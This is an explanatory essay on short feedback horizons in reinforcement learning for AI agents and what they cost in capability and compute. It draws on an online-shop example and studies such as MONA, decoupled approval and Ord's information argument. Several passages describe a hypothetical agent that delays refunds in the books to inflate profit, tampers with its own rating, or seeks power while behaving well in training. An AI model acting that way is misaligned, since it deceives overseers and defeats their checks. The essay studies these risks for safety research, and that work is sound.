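# Short feedback horizons in AI training: what they cost in capability, and whether they survive competition

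## What is a feedback horizon, and why keep it short?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system being trained, called the *agent*, takes actions, and a scoring procedure returns a number, called the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting situation to the last reward. It is usually one game for a chess program and one conversation for a chatbot.

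Reward often comes well after the action that earned it. A player wins on move 60 partly because of move 20, and the algorithm has to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit. This is *credit assignment*. The standard approach lets every action share in whatever reward comes later in the episode. At step $i$ of an episode with $T$ steps, training pushes the agent towards the action with the highest expected value of

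$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The final reward counts in full towards the first action if $\gamma = 1$, while only the immediate reward $r_i$ counts if $\gamma = 0$. Researchers call training *myopic* when only immediate or near-term reward reinforces an action.

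The *feedback horizon* is the length of time after an action within which results can affect that action's training reward. A developer can shorten it by ending episodes sooner, or by keeping episodes long and limiting how far back credit for a result can go within them.

### A shop that runs for a year

Suppose a developer trains an agent to run a small online shop for a year. The agent sets prices, orders stock, writes product pages and answers customers. The *overseer*, the person, model, or combination of the two that judges the agent's actions in training, could score it every evening, at the end of each month, or once at the end of the year. A clearance sale looks good that evening but doubtful by the end of the month. Taking new product photographs looks like a wasted afternoon at first, but may turn out by December to have been the best decision of the year.

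The overseer also chooses what to score. *Outcome feedback* rewards what happened after the agent acted. *Process feedback* rewards how good a step, or the reasoning behind it, looks without waiting for results. An especially important form of process feedback here is *approval*, the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be. Process feedback always has a short horizon, but outcome feedback can have a short one too, as the first row below shows.

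| What the overseer scores | Kind of feedback | Feedback horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Today's takings | Outcome | One day |
| The month's profit | Outcome | Up to a month |
| The year's profit | Outcome | Up to a year |
| A proposed stock order, before it goes out | Approval | None: nothing has happened yet |
| Each order of the year, reread in January with the accounts open | Outcome, in effect | Up to a year |

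In the last row, the overseer's grades depend on how things turned out. This is easy to mistake for approval because the overseer grades one action at a time.

This example involves three lengths of time that are easy to confuse. The *task length* is a year, whatever feedback the agent trained on, because the shop must run that long before anyone can judge its value. The developer chooses the feedback horizon. The third length is how far ahead the trained agent thinks, which training does not fix directly. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the last two. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, it can't have punished the agent for ignoring consequences more than six months away, since no update depended on them. But an agent rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could still learn the goal of collecting them for ever, since both goals may earn the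 same reward in training.

Carlsmith also points out that if an overseer could predict results perfectly, approval today would produce the same updates as waiting for the results. His definition still counts only consequences that have already occurred, not predicted ones. The definition of feedback horizon used here does the same, so an overseer can reward a forecast about next December while the feedback horizon stays at zero.

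### The safety argument

Designers keep horizons short because they worry about *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds in *MONA*. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns high reward by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were both necessary for the high return.

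Here is an example of the second kind from the shop. In March the agent changes a setting in the accounting software so that refunds appear in the books ninety days late. In November it sells hard to customers who will return the goods. On 31 December the accounts show the sales but not the refunds. In this example, with invented numbers, the March change loses £5 in takings that day and raises the year-end profit figure by £500.

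With year-end feedback and no discounting, the March change is worth £495 of measured profit to the agent. If the agent tries the combination by chance, training makes both parts more likely, whether or not anyone has noticed. With daily feedback, the same change is worth minus £5. The inflated figure may still appear in December, but the training algorithm never credits it to the March change.

Unfortunately, the photographs also cost £5 in March and bring in £500 by December, so rewarding daily takings discourages them just as strongly. Shortening the horizon removes the reward for honest investment along with the reward for deception. The overseer's approval is therefore needed to restore the reward for honest investment. The overseer can understand why photographs help and credit them in March with their expected value, but has no reason to credit delaying the refunds if they see no point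 in it.

David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA at Google DeepMind, stressed in an interview with Filan (2025) that the overseer does not need to detect the hack. Preparatory steps for a hack tend to look odd for the task, and the overseer only has to rate them a little below ordinary work. The main attraction of the idea is that training can avoid encouraging bad behaviour even when nobody notices it. Most remedies for reward hacking depend on somebody noticing the behaviour and changing the reward.

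Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with the *control incentive*, which an agent has over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. They prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent acting at step $i$ has a control incentive over every state and every reward from $i$ to the end of the episode. An agent that trains on one step at a time, with the overseer's forecast added to the reward, has a control incentive only over the current state, reward and approval, because later rewards do not appear in what it maximises. The theorem is about what the training objective favours and does not establish what a trained network will do.

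In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), Steven Byrnes describes the gradual failure that a short feedback horizon is meant to prevent. An agent does a little unauthorised power-seeking in the real world, benefits, and is reinforced for it. Over many rounds the behaviour grows bolder and harder to spot. The remedy he analyses never passes a training signal back through a period in which the agent acted on the world and the consequences unfolded. Instead, the agent thinks in isolation and proposes a step. In a small fraction of cases an auditor judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and the resulting update applies only to the thinking since the previous step. Byrnes accepts that this deals with the gradual failure.

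### What the argument leaves open

Withholding reward deters an agent less than penalizing it does. Filan pressed Lindner on this, noting that if the preparatory step scores exactly as well as honest work, training gives the agent no reason to avoid it, and much depends on what the agent was inclined to try first. Lindner replied that he expects honest work to score somewhat higher in practice, even with a noisy overseer. That is plausible for the refund setting, which takes time and achieves nothing visible. It is less obvious for a step that looks like routine housekeeping, and the theorem does not settle the question.

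A short horizon also doesn't prevent cheating that is rewarded within it. Under daily feedback, the November half of the refund scheme is rewarded on its own, since the day's takings include sales that customers will reverse next week. An agent scored by approval can write a persuasive case for a bad stock order. A chatbot can tell users what they like to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, in a single reply. And a day in the shop contains many actions, so daily feedback can still reward a scheme that takes several hours.

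Lindner argues that this is acceptable because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to fool people than ten steps do, and starts from a situation people still understand. Farquhar and colleagues call this a pragmatic argument. It requires the designer to shrink the step until the overseer can judge it accurately.

Tampering with the score is a special case of cheating within a step, and it has a partial fix. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent whose action can corrupt its own rating. Setting $\gamma = 0$ does not help, because the corruption arrives together with the reward. The overseer could rate each action before the agent carries it out, which is safe but slow. The paper instead has the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy, carry out one and submit the other for rating. If the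 action it carries out adds ten points to whatever score the overseer enters, those points go to the other action, and over many rounds they cancel out of the average update.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every possible rating, but many realistic attacks would not do this. In a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, standard agents tampered and decoupled agents did not. The approval signal was synthetic and accurate by design, so these experiments test the protection against tampering but provide little evidence about fallible human judges.

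The largest gap is that an agent can acquire goals in some other way. The gold-coin agent is one case. Farquhar and colleagues mention another, in which a developer instils a "character" in a model, and the model may then pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. An agent might also behave perfectly throughout training while planning towards a goal of its own, and then make a bid for power. Byrnes sets this case aside as a separate and harder problem. Short feedback removes one way that training could produce such an agent. Whether it also makes agents think in shorter spans is an empirical question, and the argument above does not depend on the answer.

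### From approval-directed agents to "supervise process"

The idea predates current language models. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. At each point, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating rather than working towards a goal. He hoped this would make mistakes milder, because a careless overseer would get a lazy assistant, while a carelessly specified goal might produce an agent that works against its owner.

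Uesato and colleagues built on this proposal and explained why approval should be paired with myopic training. An instantaneous reward, such as today's takings, leaves out the future, so the algorithm must add later rewards to it. Approval already includes the overseer's estimate of the future, so the agent can take the highest-rated action at each step without looking further ahead. Their theory assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough for this to maximise long-run reward as well. That is a demanding assumption for a shop, and even more so for a laboratory or a ministry.

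In April 2022 the research organisation Ought gave the idea a broader form in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. People build process-based systems from task breakdowns they can understand, and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Developers optimise outcome-based systems end to end on final results. One of the paper's examples is an adviser on business decisions. The outcome-based version learns from the returns on trades, product launches and hiring, so it comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to examine them thoroughly. An intermediate version also imitates human choices, but uses a prediction of long-term results only to pick among options that look about equally good. Ought expected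 most real systems to fall somewhere in the middle.

Ought gave two reasons for preferring the process end. Outcome data for long tasks, such as policy-making or forecasts over decades, is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to collect. And a capable enough system will eventually game any outcome measure if corrupting the measure is easier than doing the work. The process-based approach depends on *decomposition*, which means reducing long tasks to short ones that make sense separately. Ought called this the fundamental problem and did not claim to have solved it.

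### Cheaper, safer, weaker

The *capability cost* of a safer method is the performance a developer gives up by using it instead of the strongest method available. Many writers call this the alignment tax. Estimates of it for short-horizon training differ enormously. Byrnes thinks it could be so high that a general AI trained this way could do nothing significant, but he bases this on his expectation that such systems will learn roughly as human brains do, and says it may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues think their agents could still be strongly superhuman, but concede that almost by definition these agents will collect less reward than ordinary ones. Their example is Move 37, a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that an overseer would not have approved in advance, because it looked like a blunder even to top players.

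However, a system can earn less reward without doing worse work. The refund scheme raises the reward without helping the shop. Any loss of capability has to be measured by how well the system does what the owner wanted, and by that measure the safer method may do better on tasks where reward is easy to hack.

People who discuss short feedback often describe it as cheaper, safer and weaker, in one breath. These are separate claims, and each could be true without the others:

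- *Cheaper*: training on early judgements costs less, in money and waiting time, than training on late results. This is not automatic. A year-end profit figure takes a year to arrive and a minute to read, while 365 careful daily judgements take up a good deal of somebody's time.
- *Safer*: with the same overseer and the same information, agents trained on short feedback do less multi-step reward hacking.
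- *Weaker*: on tasks whose value shows only late, those agents do worse by the owner's real standard, even when the overseer supplies forecasts or somebody divides the task into parts.

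## What does an agent lose when its feedback stops early?

A short feedback horizon makes an agent weaker only if the results it leaves out would have changed which action training favours. The *return* of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it. Take an action in month $i$ of a task that ends in month $T$, with no discounting. The full return, and the return cut off after $H$ months, are

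$$G_i = r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad \text{and} \qquad G_i^{(H)} = r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_{i+H-1}$$

Training on the *truncated* return, which counts only the first $H$ months, does no harm if the truncated and full returns rank the same plan highest. It favours the wrong plan when one plan is ahead after $H$ months and another is ahead at the end.

### Two plans for the shop

Suppose the agent running the online shop has to choose between two plans in January. The figures are invented. Under Plan A, the shop carries on as before and earns £1,000 a month. Under Plan B, it pays for a better website and a wider range of goods, so it loses £2,000 a month in January and February, then earns £3,000 a month for the rest of the year.

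| Months counted | Plan A, running total | Plan B, running total | Plan that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | A |
| 2 | 20 | −40 | A |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | A |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| 6 | 60 | 80 | B |
| 12 | 120 | 260 | B |

Plan B yields 30 less than Plan A in each of the first two months and 20 more in each later month, so it recovers the 60 by the end of month 5. It scores higher than Plan A only if feedback continues past that point. An agent whose feedback stops earlier picks Plan A, which leaves the owner 140 worse off over the year, unless an overseer's forecast makes up for the missing months.

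As feedback lasts longer, the loss disappears all at once. The owner loses 140 with either one month or four months of feedback, and nothing with six. A developer who lengthened the horizon from one month to four would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that longer feedback was useless.

A discount factor has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. The two plans tie at a monthly $\gamma$ of about 0.79, and below that Plan A wins. Researchers often convert a discount factor into an *effective horizon* of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is a little under five months for a $\gamma$ of 0.79.

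The agent also loses out because it never starts Plan B, not because it abandons the plan halfway. The spending is over by March, and by then even one month of feedback favours staying with Plan B, by 30 to 10. An agent whose training always began in March would learn to run the bigger shop well, but it would not learn that the shop was worth building.

### Which tasks suffer

Any task whose benefits arrive long after the work resembles Plan B. Investment is the obvious example. Reputation is another, since sturdier packaging adds to the cost of every parcel now but brings customers back next season. Maintenance is a third, because an agent that stops updating the shop's software saves money every month until something breaks. Research may be the hardest case, since most attempts produce nothing to sell, and even a useful failure, such as learning that a supplier can't deliver on time, never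 shows up in a month's profit. These examples follow from the arithmetic above, but measuring the losses would require experiments on such tasks.

Short feedback does little damage when an early sign predicts the later outcome. Medical researchers rely on this when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. In the shop, a customer whose complaint the agent resolves today is more likely to order again, so scoring the day's replies may work nearly as well as scoring the year's repeat orders. But the early sign must still predict the later outcome once the agent starts optimizing for that sign, and reward hacking can break that link.

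Short feedback is also harmless when today's choice makes no difference to what is best later. People who schedule batteries, buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, have a precise version of this idea. *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines a *forecast horizon* as a look-ahead long enough that no information about later prices could change the best decision now. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) uses a related measure, the window beyond which extra information adds no profit. Both concern how far ahead a scheduler plans, but the same reasoning applies to feedback. If the shop can choose only between Plans A and B, it needs six months of feedback, and the other six months of results would not change its choice.

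### Dota 2: a longer horizon for a skilled agent

The most direct test is to train the same agent with different horizons and compare the results on one long task. OpenAI did this in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), its account of OpenAI Five, a system that beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, and a game lasts about 40 minutes on average. The system acts every 0.133 seconds, so a game contains many thousands of steps. OpenAI expressed the horizon in game time:

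$$H = \frac{0.133 \text{ seconds}}{1-\gamma}$$

OpenAI took an agent trained with a horizon of 3 minutes and resumed its training at several horizons, including 3 minutes as a baseline. It then measured how often each resulting agent beat the original. Win rates rose with the horizon up to the longest values tested, 6 to 12 minutes, but with diminishing returns. OpenAI reports the win rates only in a graph.

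This is good evidence that a skilled agent can use results from several minutes later, but not that an untrained one can. OpenAI started from a trained agent because it did not expect long-range planning from an untrained one. The gains from a longer horizon may also level off early. OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch, raising its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds but never making the planned increase to 840. That agent won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and OpenAI concluded that the longer horizon had not been important. However, the second agent also had the final version of the game and better settings from the start, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon.

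Six minutes can be enough in a game that lasts forty, probably in part because the agent was rewarded for events along the way as well as for winning. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) explains that the high discount factor shifted weight from quick gains, such as kills, towards destroying the enemy's towers and winning. A tower that falls in minute 15 is an early sign of a win in minute 40. The same paper points out that the training algorithm traced errors back through only 2.1 seconds of play at a time. A learned estimate of future reward accounted for what came later, so the length of play that an algorithm processes at once is a poor guide to the feedback horizon.

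OpenAI Five also followed a version of Plan A. At one stage its five characters tended to move as a group along one of the map's three paths, fighting whatever they met. This brought more reward soon but less later, because the team lost the resources on the other two paths. OpenAI responded by assigning characters to paths at random and penalising them for leaving, but a later test found that this had helped little. Even with a long horizon, training can credit the better plan only after the agent has tried it.

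### Spotify: from first listens to two months of listening

Recommender systems allow a similar comparison with real people. Most of them learn to predict an immediate response, such as a click. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how Spotify extended the horizon of some podcast recommendations to 60 days. The old system ranked shows by the probability that the user would listen straight away. The new one used

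$$\text{score} = P(\text{listen now}) \times (1 + \text{expected days of return over the next 60 days})$$

Suppose a celebrity interview show has a 10% chance of a first listen and brings people back on one more day, while a history series has a 6% chance and brings them back on nine more. The interview show scores 0.2 and the history series 0.6, but the old ranking would have put the interview show first.

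Spotify first tested the new score on a banner on the app's home screen, in twelve countries or regions. The banner recommended each user one show they had never played. For about 37% of users, every ranking method under test picked the same show. Among the others, the new score raised the time people spent on the recommended show over 60 days by 81%, and the number of days on which they played it by 32%. But it reduced the number of first listens, which was the measure the old system had optimised.

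The comparison isolates the effect of the horizon well, because both rankings used the same short-term predictions and the same candidate shows. But the 81% refers to a single show, and people who spend more time on one podcast may spend less on others.

A second test better shows the overall effect. For nine weeks, Spotify used the new score to rank a row of podcasts near the top of the home screen, with tens of thousands of shows eligible. In week 8, users with the new ranking listened to 1.7% more minutes of podcasts across the whole app. The number who had found at least one show they kept playing (on three or more days, for at least two hours in total) rose by 5.4%. These gains are small, but only one row of the app had changed. They took weeks to build up, so a shorter experiment would have understated them.

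Both tests measured listening rather than satisfaction, and Spotify's own researchers ran them. The system also used past records to estimate the value of one decision, with the rest of the app unchanged, rather than learning by trial and error over 60-day episodes. Even this was difficult, because one recommendation has a tiny effect on what somebody does over two months. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how a single unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They made it manageable by assuming that a recommendation affects later listening only through the user's first contact with the show, and the banner test supported this assumption.

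### When a shorter horizon does better

If late results are that noisy, an agent with little data may do better to ignore them. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out why. They studied an agent that plans with a *model*, an estimate, drawn from past experience, of what each action leads to. The owner judges the agent by the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the agent may plan with a smaller one, $\gamma$. With a perfect model, planning with a smaller $\gamma$ saves computation and otherwise can't help. With a model based on $n$ observations of each action in each state, the agent's loss compared with the best possible behaviour is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

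$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that are best under at least one possible model of the world. The first term is truncation loss, which is zero when $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is loss from errors in the model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. The bound is therefore lowest at an intermediate horizon, which gets longer as $n$ grows.

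Model errors add up over time, as the shop example shows. Suppose Plan C also loses 20 in each of the first two months, but then earns only 12 a month. Its true twelve-month total is 80, less than Plan A's 120. The agent has records from only a few similar shops and overestimates the later income at 17 a month. Over twelve months, it predicts that Plan C will earn 130, so it chooses that plan. Over five months, it predicts 11 for Plan C and 50 for Plan A, so it correctly rejects Plan C. The error of 5 a month, which starts in the third month, adds up to 50 over twelve months but only 15 over five.

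A longer horizon also gives the agent more ways to overfit. At $\gamma = 0$, barring ties, the only policy that can be best is the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the number of policies that could be best is at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$, or 256 in a world with ten states and two actions. With so many candidates, one is likely to look excellent by chance in a small data set. A short horizon limits this overfitting by ruling out most of the candidates.

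Jiang and colleagues checked this in 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, giving the agent between 5 and 50 short records of experience. For every amount of data, the best planning factor was on average well below the owner's discount factor of 0.99, and it rose as the data increased. They then tried a planner with an accurate simulator that could run only a limited number of simulated trials. An intermediate planning depth again did best, and the best depth increased as the number of trials rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

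Randomly generated worlds probably understate the loss from a short horizon. Every action leads at random to one of five states, so its influence soon fades and the agent has few chances to give up reward now for more later. The truncation term in the formula has the opposite bias, because it assumes the worst possible world. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of the rewards and of the world's dynamics that keep truncation loss small even when the model is accurate.

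Later work finds the same trade-off in other settings. *POMRL* (2022) also found that more data favoured a longer planning horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a trained planner looked, without changing its model, and found that looking further was not always better because prediction errors compounded. That planner replans from a new observation after every action, so it needs reliable predictions only about 3 to 12 steps ahead.

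These results are all about planning with an imperfect model, and they apply to training feedback only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since credit assignment also has to pick out the effect of one action from noisy later results. If the analogy holds, a short horizon helps only while data are scarce.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent works in *turns*. In each turn, it writes an action, such as a search or a line of code, and then reads the result. Many developers give a single reward at the end of the attempt, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to $\gamma = 1$. Feedback therefore already extends to the end of the attempt, and the experiments below test the effect of shortening it.

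Most papers that compare "step-level" with "trajectory-level" reward (a trajectory is the record of one attempt) don't test what happens when feedback stops early. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that estimates of a step's value are unreliable because the returns used to calculate them also depend on everything that happens afterwards. Step-level credit of this kind therefore still uses late results, but divides the credit more finely. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) combines both kinds of credit in a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing either kind lowered success substantially, and step-level credit mattered most on the more demanding tasks.

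Some methods score each step without waiting for later results. In *FaithMed* (2026), which trains small models to reason from medical evidence, adding a reward for the quality of each reasoning step raised accuracy by about 9 points. Scoring the reasoning once per attempt was less reliable. The step scores were added to the reward for a correct answer, so this doesn't show that they would work without it.

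*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (2026) compared models rewarded for correct individual calls to software tools, for completing the whole workflow, or for both. Models trained only on individual calls made nearly perfect calls but lost the ability to coordinate a sequence of them. When only the workflow was rewarded, models got the order right but filled the calls with nonsense. The combined reward worked best. The loss of coordination is close to what we would expect from cutting feedback short, but the two rewards also check different things, so the shorter span may not be the only cause.

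*ProCredit* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment that changes only the discount factor, $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a turn twenty turns before the end gets about 36% of the credit for the final result. Raising $\gamma$ to 1 increased the task completion score more in larger models, by about 3, 10 and 13 points in models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

However, the mechanism is different from the one in the shop. Discounting gives the same turn less credit in a longer attempt, whether or not the task needed the extra turns, so it penalizes length. The discounted agents learned to finish early, and at the two smaller sizes their attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than those of a standard method. This helps when speed is the goal. In *GEM* (2025), an agent had to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller", and discounting pushed it towards the best strategy, which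 is to halve the range each time.

Other researchers shorten feedback by capping the length of training attempts. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained a model that keeps notes for a game-playing agent, using attempts of either two or five turns, and then tested it over ten games in a row. The model trained on five-turn attempts did better, and its lead widened over the ten games. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents with a cap of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The longer caps helped on a complicated site that needed exploration and made little difference on a simpler one. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) raised the limit from 4 to 6 turns on a question-answering task and found almost no change in accuracy. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the limit clearly stopped helping past a certain point on two sets of tool-use tasks.

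The shop example suggests that plateaus should appear once the horizon covers the last result that matters. But a cap also limits how much the agent can do, so an agent that has never trained past turn 5 may fail at turn 15 because it has had no practice there, even if its feedback was otherwise fine. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that allowing many turns from the start often made training collapse, because the model filled them with redundant reasoning and pointless actions. It therefore raises the limit in stages. *Long-MDR* (2026) does the same for a research agent, building up to 75 turns, because early attempts at full length tended to end in many poor actions after the agent had already gone wrong. This fits the analysis of scarce data, since a weak agent's late turns contain little worth learning from. In both systems the short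 horizon is temporary, and the developers lengthen it as the agent improves.

*ML-Agent* (2025) reports the clearest advantage for short feedback. Its agents learn machine-learning engineering, where the job is to improve a program that learns from data. Step-wise training takes a single situation from an expert's record and rewards only the agent's next action. It improved agents faster than training on whole attempts did, and the results carried over better to new tasks, where agents trained on whole attempts gained only 2.86% on average. This task suits short feedback unusually well, because running the changed program quickly shows whether it got better. The expert had also made all the earlier choices, so the agent started from situations the expert had set up. Both methods ran for only 39 updates, which may have been too few for the slower one to catch up.

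When training on long attempts helps, the benefit may be hard to see in any single action. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) traces the gains mainly to carrying out long sequences of actions and recovering from errors, with no consistent improvement in individual steps. The advantage could shrink or reverse when the agent had fewer turns. A developer who tests only single steps or short tasks could therefore miss most of what an agent loses when its feedback stops early.

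## What does it cost to give feedback after months or years?

Longer feedback can teach the shop agent that Plan B is worth choosing, but somebody has to pay for it. A developer who trains on year-end profit instead of daily takings faces four costs:

- *Computation*: the agent has to make a year's worth of decisions to earn a single reward.
- *Calendar time*: the result does not exist until December, however many computers the developer owns.
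- *Scarcity*: training needs many comparable attempts, and few owners will let a half-trained agent run their shop for a year.
- *Noise*: between a decision in March and the accounts in December, a competitor closes, postage goes up and fashions change.

How long feedback takes to arrive can have little to do with how much computation a task uses. Suppose an agent writes one advertisement and finds out six months later how many customers it brought in. That takes a few seconds of computation and six months of calendar time. An agent that works through a long mathematical proof may use a great deal of computation, but a program can check the proof the same afternoon.

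Short feedback takes more of the overseer's time than feedback at the end of the year. If an overseer takes ten minutes to judge one day's work carefully, judging every day's work at 10,000 shops for a year takes about 608,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for some 340 people. Reading the shops' year-end profit figures, at a minute each, takes 167 hours. So short feedback saves money only if the overseer is cheap, perhaps because it is a model or checks only a small sample of days.

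### Computation: Ord's information argument

Language models first go through *pre-training*, in which they learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can gain from the computation used in each stage. He measures this in *bits* per token. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

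In pre-training, every token comes with the right answer. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model can learn from each token. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits once the model can guess most tokens from their context. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model learns at most one bit from a whole attempt. Early reasoning models wrote over 10,000 tokens per attempt on hard problems, so they learned less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that agent tasks that take a person about an hour and a half use a million tokens, which would yield less than a millionth of a bit per token. Longer tasks yield even less per token, and Ord cites Steve Newman's point that learning one bit per month from month-long projects is slow progress.

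One bit is the best case. If the agent passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$I(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this formula in *bits per sample* to show how little an agent learns from tasks it nearly always fails.

| Success rate | Most bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
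| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

This is worse for long tasks, because they are usually harder. If an agent gets each stage of a task right 90% of the time, and the stages are independent and must all succeed, it completes a ten-stage task 35% of the time and a 44-stage task about 1% of the time. Each attempt at the 44-stage task uses more tokens and yields less. Patel adds that training at low success rates is erratic, since most batches of attempts contain no successes and the occasional success changes the model sharply.

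The formula is symmetrical, so a task the agent passes 99% of the time also yields 0.08 bits. Ord notes that this limits the benefit of training on shorter tasks instead, if the agent can already do them.

### What a bit is worth

If reinforcement learning conveys so little information, a model should need little room to store what it learns. Researchers at the company Thinking Machines tested this in *LoRA Without Regret* by freezing a model with 8 billion parameters and training only a small add-on. On mathematics problems, an add-on with 3 million parameters did as well as training the whole model. The researchers had expected this from a count like Ord's, in which about 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each and one bit per attempt, come to 320,000 bits.

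This result fits Ord's ceiling, but it weakens the conclusion people tend to draw from that ceiling, because those few bits were enough to make the model much better at mathematics. The main reply to Ord is that some bits are more valuable than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten updates, which would be far too few in pre-training. It also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than rewarding success, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. The essay's explanation is that most tokens in an attempt could have been different without affecting the result, so signals about them are noise for the task, whereas the pass-or-fail signal is entirely about whether the attempt succeeded.

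The essay is openly speculative, and it accepts part of Ord's argument. Reinforcement learning still provides few bits of information, so it works only when the model is already close to being able to do the task. Developers therefore first train the model on examples that resemble the task, until it succeeds some of the time. The essay also assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants. If it doesn't, well-targeted bits would teach the model the refund scheme just as efficiently.

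Ord anticipates much of this. He describes his figures as upper limits, accepts that much internet text is hardly worth learning, and guesses that the shortage of information will lead to narrow skills rather than weak ones.

A late result can also give a developer more than one bit. Ord suggests scoring partial success, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. In the shop example, the overseer can get more by grading individual stock orders in January with the accounts open. Marking 1,000 of them good or bad gives up to 1,000 bits, where the profit target gave one. Ord's argument therefore applies to results that are sparse compared with the work done, and late results don't have to be sparse. The advertisement, for example, gives one bit for perhaps a hundred tokens of work, even though the result takes six months to arrive.

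Patel observes that an entrepreneur learns far more from what she saw while running her last company than from the bare fact that it failed. He does not think anyone knows the equivalent for AI systems. If somebody finds it, the one-bit ceiling will matter much less.

### Ord's separate claims about returns and running costs

Ord makes two other claims that are easy to confuse with the information argument. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimates that using 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning improves results only as much as letting the finished model use 100 times as much computation per problem. He also argues that most of the recent gains come from longer outputs, which users pay for every time they use the model.

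The research group Epoch AI answered these claims about returns and running costs, but not the information argument, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It considers the data on returns thin, because Ord had to read slopes off a few points on charts without absolute numbers. It also cites a study in which a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, so the cost of running any particular capability soon shrinks.

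Ord writes that the poor returns fit the information argument, but the fit is only partial. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more computation at every level of skill, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart and rise just as steeply. The curve flattens only if the model learns less from each token as training goes on. This happens when attempts get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times more computation yields only 10 times more updates.

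Epoch AI's point about prices also applies to training, because much of the cost of training an agent is the cost of running it. If running an agent of a given ability costs a fifth as much next year, the same budget pays for attempts five times as long. Lower prices help less at the frontier, where developers train the newest and most expensive models, and they don't shorten the months or years before feedback arrives.

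### Calendar time: 10,000 shops at once

The natural response to a slow task is to run many copies of the agent at once. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 copies day and night. When all the copies have finished a task, the developer updates the agent, which completes one *round* of learning.

| | One-hour tasks | One-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
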